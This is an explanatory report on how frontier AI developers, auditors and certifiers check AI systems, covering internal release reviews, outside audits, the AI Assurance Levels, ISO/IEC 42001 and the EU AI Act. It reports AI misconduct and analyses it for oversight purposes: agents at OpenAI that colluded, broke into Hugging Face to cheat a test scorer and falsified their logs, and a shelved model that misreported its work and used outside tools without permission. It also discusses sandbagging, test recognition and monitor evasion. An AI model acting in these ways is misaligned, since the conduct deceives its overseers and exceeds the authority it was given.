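Adding lines of defence also adds delay. The Bank of England heard that cautious risk functions may slow the introduction of AI, partly because they have too few people who understand it. Participants disagreed about whether that much caution was desirable.

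### Who can stop a release at a frontier developer

Frontier developers have some of these roles, but they wrote most of the rules themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, employees test the model, and a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the results and recommends what to do. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

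Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who together decided whether the model could go ahead. They shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal safety councils approved the response to a dangerous capability.

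At a bank that follows SS1/23, the validators and the executive who wants to use the model report to different people. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, the safety group only advises, and the chief executive who decides whether to follow its advice is also responsible for the company's growth. This combination of duties tends to favour a launch in doubtful cases. The board can correct such a decision, but only if it learns of the disagreement and is willing to overrule the chief executive.

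In 2026 OpenAI extended its internal checks to the period before release. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company's own tests in August could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

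OpenAI has also described a two-week pause in some of its training, including part of Astra's, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. It held back some larger training runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August once new safety and security requirements were in place. Before its own staff can use models of this kind, OpenAI now requires them to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests how closely a model's behaviour matches what people want. The early check makes sense because a capable model that ignores instructions could do damage inside the company long before any customer sees it.

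OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but restricted its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes. Like the bank's validator, OpenAI limited the model's use instead of rejecting it.

That August, days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differ. But each had judged its own safeguards, so their announcements gave outsiders little basis for comparing the safeguards.

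### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest public case of an internal review stopping a release came on 28 September 2026. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was scrapping the release because of safety concerns researchers had raised during internal testing (relayed by Reuters in CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

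Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the new model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). But she said it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more inclined to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. These faults are worse in combination, because a user can't correct an unauthorised action that the model hasn't reported.

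OpenAI's testers raised concerns about a more capable model days or weeks before its launch, and the company canceled the release. By the banking regulators' standard, this is good evidence that the testers had influence. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a model for safety reasons.

The case is weaker evidence of what would happen if safety and profit conflicted more sharply. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. The earlier delay over cyber capabilities is a somewhat better test, because much of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on people who aren't OpenAI's customers, though the company would also have suffered if someone had used its model in a serious attack.

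### One board, and no record of lost arguments

All three lines of defence answer to the same board. Internal audit can tell the directors that managers ignored a validator, but if the directors prefer the managers' view, nobody else in the company can overrule them. Directors have reasons to be careful, since they are responsible for the company's long-term survival, while a product manager may be thinking only of the next quarter. But they have less reason to worry about harm to outsiders that never affects the company. In August both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings, which can make a delay more expensive.

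Banks share this weakness, but a supervisor can inspect their internal records. A British bank must compare its practices with SS1/23 at least once a year, write down its plans for fixing any shortcomings, and give these documents to the PRA if asked. Its list of models should also include what validators found and which problems remain unsolved.

The public has no such view of AI developers' decisions. People know about GPT-6.1 Astra because the testers' concerns prevailed. If managers overrule a tester and release a model, outsiders can't distinguish it from a model nobody objected to. Suppose safety staff at one company opposed two releases in a year and stopped one, while staff at another opposed ten and stopped one. Each company could truthfully announce that its safety team had blocked a release, although the second had overruled its team nine times.

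A log of objections that records who decided each one and why would distinguish the two companies. Developers could include such a log in the internal controls they promised under the White House accord. Outsiders have begun to review some developers' risk reports, but a reviewer who sees only the finished report may never learn that someone inside the company disagreed with it. To find out, the reviewer needs to see the log or speak privately with the people who objected.

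## How an outside audit of an AI developer works

Outside auditors often have only weeks or months to reach a conclusion that strangers will rely on. Brundage and colleagues propose a standard audit procedure that builds on the usual workflow in other industries. The example below goes through the main steps with invented numbers.

A developer uses AI agents to write and run code inside the company. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the agents' activity and flags anything they aren't allowed to do. The developer claims the monitor catches at least 90% of violations, based on a test in which it caught 940 of the 1,000 violations that engineers staged. The board wants an outside opinion on that claim.

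### Agreeing what to examine

The auditor and the developer first sign a contract that sets the audit's scope and each side's duties. They also agree on criteria, which state what the auditor will judge and how much evidence is enough. Here the main criterion is the 90% figure. Many audits have no such figure. Brundage and colleagues note that frontier AI has no generally accepted criteria that are detailed enough, so auditors have to borrow from regulations, technical standards and the company's own promises. A company can therefore pass more easily if its promises are vague.

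A narrow scope can do more damage than a mistake in the testing. If the contract covers only the coding agents, the auditor may never look at research agents that have wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their own methods and to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected. They also recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor writes down the questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can change the pass marks afterwards.

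### Gathering evidence and repeating tests

The auditor asks for the monitor's design documents, the test results, logs of the agents' activity, and access to the monitor itself. To protect its trade secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work at its offices, on a device it monitors, or in a "clean room", an isolated digital workspace. The workspace should also stop the developer from watching the auditor's tests, because a developer that sees the tests can prepare the model for them.

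The developer supplies the evidence, so it can leave out unfavorable parts, on purpose or by accident. The auditor can guard against this by choosing a random sample of logs and by comparing internal documents with the company's public statements. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the gap against the company (an "adverse inference"), as financial auditors do.

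The auditor then reruns 100 of the 1,000 staged violations, chosen at random. The monitor catches 93, close to the developer's 94%, so the developer probably ran the test as described and reported the result accurately. But the engineers may have adjusted the monitor until it caught those particular violations, and a rerun can't detect that.

### Running new tests

To find out, the auditor stages 200 new violations. The monitor catches only 150, or 75%.

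New tests can also mislead. The auditor's test violations may not resemble what agents really do, or the company may have supplied a different version of the monitor from the one it uses. A capable model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. An auditor who doesn't try hard enough to bring out an ability may wrongly conclude that the model lacks it.

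The company could also spoil the next audit by training its models on the auditor's test cases. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on these cases without the auditor's consent. They also suggest auditors put marker text in the cases to show later whether a model had been trained on them.

### Interviewing staff

Written policies don't always match what people do. In an interview, an engineer mentions that one research team switched the monitor off a month ago because it slowed their work. The auditor confirms this in the logs. Testing the monitor's accuracy would not have revealed that the team had switched it off.

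Interviews depend on staff feeling safe enough to speak. An engineer may say nothing if a manager is in the room or if the auditor might name the source. For audits at the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues recommend giving whistleblowers protected channels and even rewards.

### Corrections and the report

The developer now gets a draft and a chance to correct factual errors. It points out that in 20 of the 200 new cases, company policy allowed what the agent did, so the monitor was correct not to flag it. The auditor checks the policy, agrees and removes those cases. The monitor's score rises to 150 out of 180, or 83%, which is still too far below 90% to be explained by chance.

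The developer also asks the auditor to describe the result as "broadly in line with expectations". That wording would change the conclusion without correcting any fact, so the auditor refuses. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record such objections and send unresolved disputes to arbitration.

The final report should state the audit's scope, anything the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. Under the same proposal, the board and senior executives receive the full report, and the public receives a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair.

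Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relays a Reuters report that both companies negotiated for control over what independent auditors could publish. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts as a way to protect confidential information. It is reasonable for a company to remove trade secrets, but if it can also remove criticism, readers can't tell whether a favourable report reflects the auditor's opinion or the company's.

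### Four levels of assurance

The monitor audit would deserve less trust if the auditor had only reread the developer's test results. Brundage and colleagues designed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show such differences. The dates and costs are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
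| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety documents, sample logs and some training data; interviews across the company | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any relevant person, record or decision | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Access as at AAL-3, plus records that reveal tampering, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

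The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the developer. At AAL-1, auditors take most of the developer's statements at face value. They might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. But they could easily miss an ability that only skilled prompting brings out, or a model that the developer hasn't mentioned.

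At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, including reruns of the company's tests. They can catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they could uncover most deliberate concealment, for example by accounting for all the company's computing power to check for a large undisclosed training run.

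AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties. Several independent teams would check the company on the assumption that it has the money and motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on technology that still needs a lot of work, so the dates given for them are more hopeful than predictive.

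### METR reviews Anthropic's sabotage report

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It used "sabotage" to mean actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as spoiling safety research or corrupting the training data of future models. METR examined that argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), as it had done for earlier models in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

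On 11 February, Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report. It also shared a draft review by its own stress-testing staff and answered questions on more than two dozen points. METR combined this information with public research and its own measurements of the model's abilities. It sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February and submitted the final text for publication review on 4 March.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion but doubted some of the reasoning. Its main objection concerned Anthropic's tests for hidden bad intentions, which relied heavily on simulated scenarios. A model may behave well only because it recognises the simulation, and METR thought Anthropic had not analysed this possibility in enough depth. METR also listed misbehaviour that those tests had missed. In one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. That was probably over twice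 its predecessor's rate, although METR called the comparison "not rigorous".

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. But five of the 16 had at first said that this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR couldn't tell whether the follow-up had corrected a misunderstanding or pressured them.

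Anthropic's private answers eased some of METR's concerns and raised another. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded the model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks but that staff had checked those by hand, and METR became less concerned. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment was flawed and had probably overstated the model's skill at secretly completing side tasks. METR became slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

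METR had to take much of this on trust. It describes written exchanges with Anthropic but does not mention rerunning Anthropic's tests or holding interviews. METR also had not yet tested whether Opus 4.6 could evade a monitor without writing out its reasoning, so it extrapolated from early results on the previous model. The three-week timetable fits AAL-1, but Brundage and colleagues list documents like the unredacted safety argument under AAL-2.

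METR also said it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. An auditor judging a model before release won't have that evidence.

Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published both versions of its review, so readers can see what Anthropic's first draft lacked. Anthropic could redact or veto the review, but the only change it required was vaguer wording on one minor point. It had also let METR announce that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed a veto. METR wants to remove the general veto in future.

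### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices finding out what the agents had done and why. They took no payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access.

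The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat. The investigators concluded that the agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Some agents also falsified parts of their own activity records. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of these entries were small trials of the technique.

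The agreement with OpenAI limited the work to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The test had contributed, because an estimated 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to solve by the permitted method, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

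That was a fair question, but the answers to some of the questions left out might have reflected worse on OpenAI. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether its plans to prevent a repeat would work. The agreed period also ended on 13 July, although the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that date.

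In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) treat the investigation as a sign that auditors have little authority, even after a serious incident. They point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use it either, which may explain the restriction, but the investigators still couldn't test how the model would behave under other conditions.

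OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had used, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they had no direct access to the company's systems and had to request each set of data.

The first set had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board. The investigators then chose 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript each one came from. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had planned for two days of work, but the investigators substantially revised their report after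 each later visit, so the shorter investigation would have produced a worse account.

Nobody could read all this material in six days, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They checked samples of its work by hand and found errors that they had missed for some time. They saw no sign that the model had lied about the other agents but couldn't rule it out. A model from another company would have been more independent, but sending it the transcripts would have raised confidentiality problems.

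This analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The credits alone fall within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit, so their estimate may be too low for investigations with this much data.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. One marked redaction covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which readers would need in order to judge why it behaved as it did. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. Readers can't see what difference the comments made.

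OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and noted in it that the outside assessment had informed the report. The investigators had not seen the report before publication and had not checked its claims, so their work is not an endorsement of it.

### When a sound finding misleads

If an auditor had spent that summer testing the models OpenAI sold to the public and found them well behaved, the finding could have been correct but still given a false picture of the company, because an internal research prototype accounted for about 95% of the agents in the incident. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness, the first of their four abstraction errors.

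A second error is to assume that a system is safe because its parts are, a problem Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still cause harm when it has tools and can work for days. Together, the Hugging Face agents achieved things that the investigators thought a single agent probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time. Testing the agents one at a time would have missed this. Auditors can also make the opposite error, since a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk inside a system that restricts it well.

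Boundary mismatch happens when the auditor checks the wrong defences. A company may protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and filters but leave the model's weights on a poorly secured server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

The remaining error, configuration drift, occurs when the audited version no longer matches the one in use. To avoid all four errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its models and systems, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Few auditors can do that in a few weeks. An easier precaution is for the auditor to state the conditions under which the finding would apply to the rest of the company. In the monitor example, the auditor could write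 that the 83% figure holds only for teams that keep the monitor switched on.

### Rival labs and embedded assessors

Developers have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some safeguards switched off, and both published the results. The testers were experts who built similar models, and their tests were new to the company being tested. But a rival may gain from finding faults, or may go easy in the hope of gentle treatment in return. The exchange also covered only released models, so it was open to portfolio blindness.

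Several outside assessments in 2026 went further inside the companies:

- METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot on the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning.
- In May, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on the danger of AI automating research and development.
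- In October, METR reported that a trial attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring had exposed several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

All three looked at risks that a test of the finished product could miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo would get more work under such a system, but the incident supports its argument about timing.

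OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot of this kind on 16 November 2026 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilot's protocols cover scope, a secure workspace, talks with employees, disputes and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff would spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. They planned to look at training, evaluations, how the models are used inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning.

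Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the audit's scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Outsiders can't yet tell whose account of the agreement is right. But Apollo had secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public. Without such a right, an auditor might have to accept a narrower scope in silence.

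Even before this dispute, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had welcomed the pilot but judged it weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman had pledged access equal to an employee's. The White House accord doesn't specify how much access auditors must get or how long an audit may take. Stan notes that the accord's commitments are voluntary and that it sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

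### Why results expire

Two months after the monitor audit, the developer replaces the monitor with a cheaper model. The auditor's figure of 83% was correct, but it now describes a system that nobody uses. Financial auditors can sign off on last year's accounts because last year won't change, but people who read an AI audit usually want to know about the system running today.

METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much evidence from an older model applies to a newer one. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was unlikely to have developed dangerous goals. METR, which had private information about the changes in training, thought they were too large for the older model's good behaviour to offer strong reassurance. It wanted experiments showing that changes of that size don't affect a model's behaviour much.

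Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, such as the model version, the safety settings and how people use the system. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the low risk would extend to other models in the near future. METR said the claim should be conditional on no other major AI developer using Claude on a large scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. If that condition fails, readers know they can no longer rely on the conclusion.

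Checking every condition all the time would be expensive, so the proposal would check things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as safety culture and the rules for approving a release, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor settings and model behaviour, and alert the auditor when they moved outside agreed limits. An important change would automatically suspend the certificate until someone had reviewed the change.

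It is hard to decide which changes are important. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for the size of error that matters, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. If every small update triggers a review, auditors will waste time and developers will resent the delay. If the developer decides, it can label a risky change as minor, much as Boeing did with MCAS. The developer should tell the auditor about planned changes, but the auditor also needs a way to detect unreported ones.

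Continuous monitoring also depends on accurate logs, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had learned to put false entries in theirs. Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident records only at AAL-4, mainly as protection against dishonest companies. Developers that let capable agents run inside their own systems may need such records well before AAL-4, even if everyone at the company is honest.

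## How certification bodies certify AI systems and are themselves accredited

Few buyers will read a full audit report on an AI developer. A certificate is a shorter statement that the developer meets a standard. How far buyers can rely on it depends on what the standard requires, how well the certification body did its work, and whether anyone checks the certification body.

### Who checks the certifier

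Standards bodies such as ISO publish requirements but leave certification to others, many of them private companies. When an accreditation body assesses a certifier, it reads the certifier's procedures and a sample of its files, reviews its staff's qualifications, and joins some of its visits to clients. Accreditation bodies in different countries also review one another so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another.

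| Who checks | Whom they check | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| Certification body | The company that develops or uses AI | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation body | The certification body | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
| Accreditation bodies from other countries | The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The accreditation body sees only a few of a certifier's audits, so accreditation is good evidence that the certifier is competent in general but weak evidence that any particular certificate is right.

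In many countries a firm without accreditation can lawfully sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and a buyer may not notice that the firm is unaccredited. Governments can prevent this by deciding who may audit and certify. The EU does so for notified bodies, and some US lawmakers want states to license AI auditors directly.

### A company seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. An organisation that follows it must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI and the effects on people, and check whether its controls work. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation writes a "statement of applicability" that shows which it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. Certifiers audit the organisation under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for certifying every kind of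 management system.

A hypothetical company with 150 employees sells software that ranks job applicants. It chooses a certification body, and they agree that the certificate will cover the ranking tool but not a chatbot the company is still testing. The certification body works out how many days the audit needs. It also confirms that it hasn't advised on the company's management system, because otherwise it would be judging its own advice.

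The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditor reviews the company's documents, including its policy, risk assessment, statement of applicability and internal audit results. The company's assessment of effects on people covers applicants' privacy but not age discrimination. The auditor points this out, and the company fills the gap before the site audit.

In the second stage, the auditor visits the company to see whether staff do what the documents describe. The company's procedure requires someone outside the development team to approve the test results before each release. The auditor samples eight of the past year's 20 releases and finds no approval for three. Engineers explain that they thought small updates were exempt. A single missing approval would probably have been a minor nonconformity, but three cast doubt on whether the control works, so the auditor records a major one.

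To fix this, the company has to find the cause and remove it, not just sign the three forms late. It therefore changes its release software to block any update that lacks an approval. The certifier then checks that the change works. If the certifier can't confirm the correction within six months of the site audit, it must repeat the second stage.

Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit reviews the file and decides whether to issue the certificate, which lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit of part of the system, and would certainly recheck the release approvals. The certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company stops following its own rules. To renew the certificate, the company needs a full recertification audit before the three years end.

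### What ISO/IEC 42006 demands of the certifier

An auditor who knows only information security could confirm that the company tests every release without realising that the test data included applicants from the training data. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, addresses this gap in knowledge. It adds to the requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, the standard includes specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff because the certification market is new. Accreditation bodies can use the standard as a checklist when they assess a certifier.

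The standard's impartiality rules may be too narrow now that auditors use AI themselves. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that these rules cover who controls the auditor, but not whether the auditor's AI tools run on the same model as the system under audit, or whether the audited company could have altered the records it hands over.

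A certifier's AI tool adds less protection if it uses the same model as the company's own AI checker, because the two tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. Both will miss a given fault only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) if their misses are unrelated, but 10% of the time if they always fail together, in which case the second tool adds nothing. For tools with equal miss rates *p* and correlation *ρ* between their misses, the chance that both miss a fault is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.5, that chance is 5.5%.

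Adding more tools of the same kind helps little. If the correlation between tools is *ρ*, a panel of *n* tools is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so at a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand tools are equivalent to fewer than two.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, an outside firm whose tool shares the company's AI model family finds and reports 8.9% of faults in the worst case, while an internal team with different AI models and well-protected records finds and reports 51.6%. These figures come from assumed inputs rather than observed audits, and the second drops to 30.6% under another reading of one assumption. The model also leaves out faults that human auditors find, so it applies less well to ISO/IEC 42001 audits, where people still read the files and hold the interviews. But it is still a good reason for certifiers to disclose which AI models they use, and accreditation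 bodies could easily ask for this information.

### A good management system can produce a bad model

Before certifying the recruitment company, the auditor checked that it tests its software for bias, keeps the results and has someone approve them. Nobody at the certification body measured whether the software ranks older applicants unfairly. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum for bias or error, so the company can choose a lenient limit, meet it and still be certified.

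Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, Desai's firm, had certified the company's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. Just over a year later, METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The two findings are compatible because Schellman examined how the company runs its AI work, while METR examined an argument about a particular model.

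The certificate is still worth something. Without the audit, the recruitment company might have gone on releasing updates that nobody independent had approved.

Newer private schemes are meant to add tests of the product itself. Desai reports that AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the company AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination together with AIUC-1 certification. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, over matters such as privacy. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, and certification includes technical tests that the certifier repeats every quarter.

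Quarterly tests are clearly better than an annual visit for a product that changes often, but they still leave a gap if a company replaces the model behind its agent a week after the test. AIUC also arranges insurance for AI agents, which should encourage careful testing, since insurers pay when an insured agent does damage. Nineteenth-century German boiler inspectors combined inspection with insurance in much the same way. However, AIUC also benefits when more companies obtain its certificate, which could tempt it to make the standard easier. Buyers will need published results, including how many agents fail, to tell which incentive is stronger.

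### Which systems need a notified body

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems, but lets many developers do it themselves. The Act calls the company that sells a system under its own name, usually the developer, the "provider". The rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* depend on what the system is for.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
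|---|---|
| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration or justice | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or emotions | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment |

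Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested and listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. The Commission can also write common specifications itself as a substitute for harmonised standards.

The recruitment company can therefore assess its own software, although an unfair ranking could keep thousands of people from getting a job. The sepsis model would probably need assessment by a notified body if the supplier sold it in the EU, because European device law requires this for most software that guides diagnosis or treatment. The difference has more to do with the history of product regulation than with how much harm each system could do, since medical devices already had notified bodies before the AI Act and recruitment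 software did not.

The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for the uses in the table's first row. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. When biometric systems for police, immigration or asylum authorities need an outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority does it instead of a private certifier.

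### Two ways to assess the same system

Under the self-assessment procedure, which the Act calls internal control, the provider checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outside party has to review any of this before the product is sold, though regulators can demand the documents afterwards.

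The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the procedure for assessment by a notified body. For example, a company that sells software for identifying people in a stadium crowd applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not submitted the same application to another. This stops the company from running several assessments at once and keeping the most favourable.

The notified body first assesses the quality management system, much as an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would. It then examines the product's technical documentation and has a right to see the training data where relevant. It can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body must run its own. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only after every other reasonable way of checking has failed.

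If the AI system meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. If not, the notified body must refuse and give detailed reasons. A failure caused by the training data is especially expensive because the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

The provider must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether to extend the certificate or require a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in the original documents don't count as substantial modifications and need no new assessment. The notified body also carries out periodic audits, and may visit the premises where the provider develops the system and test it again.

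This procedure is much stricter than certification of a management system, because the assessor has to reach a conclusion about a specific product. But it starts from the provider's own documents, and a notified body that is satisfied with the provider's tests might never run the software, which would leave it with little direct evidence of how the product behaves.

### Later dates and missing standards

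Providers of high-risk AI systems don't yet have to follow either procedure. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to biometric systems and the uses in the first row of the table, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation also moved machinery out of the main regime, so machinery law will set the AI safety requirements for machines.

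A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the delayed rules apply can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. The recruitment company therefore has a reason to launch early and then avoid major changes, even ones that would make its rankings fairer. Systems that public authorities use must comply by August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

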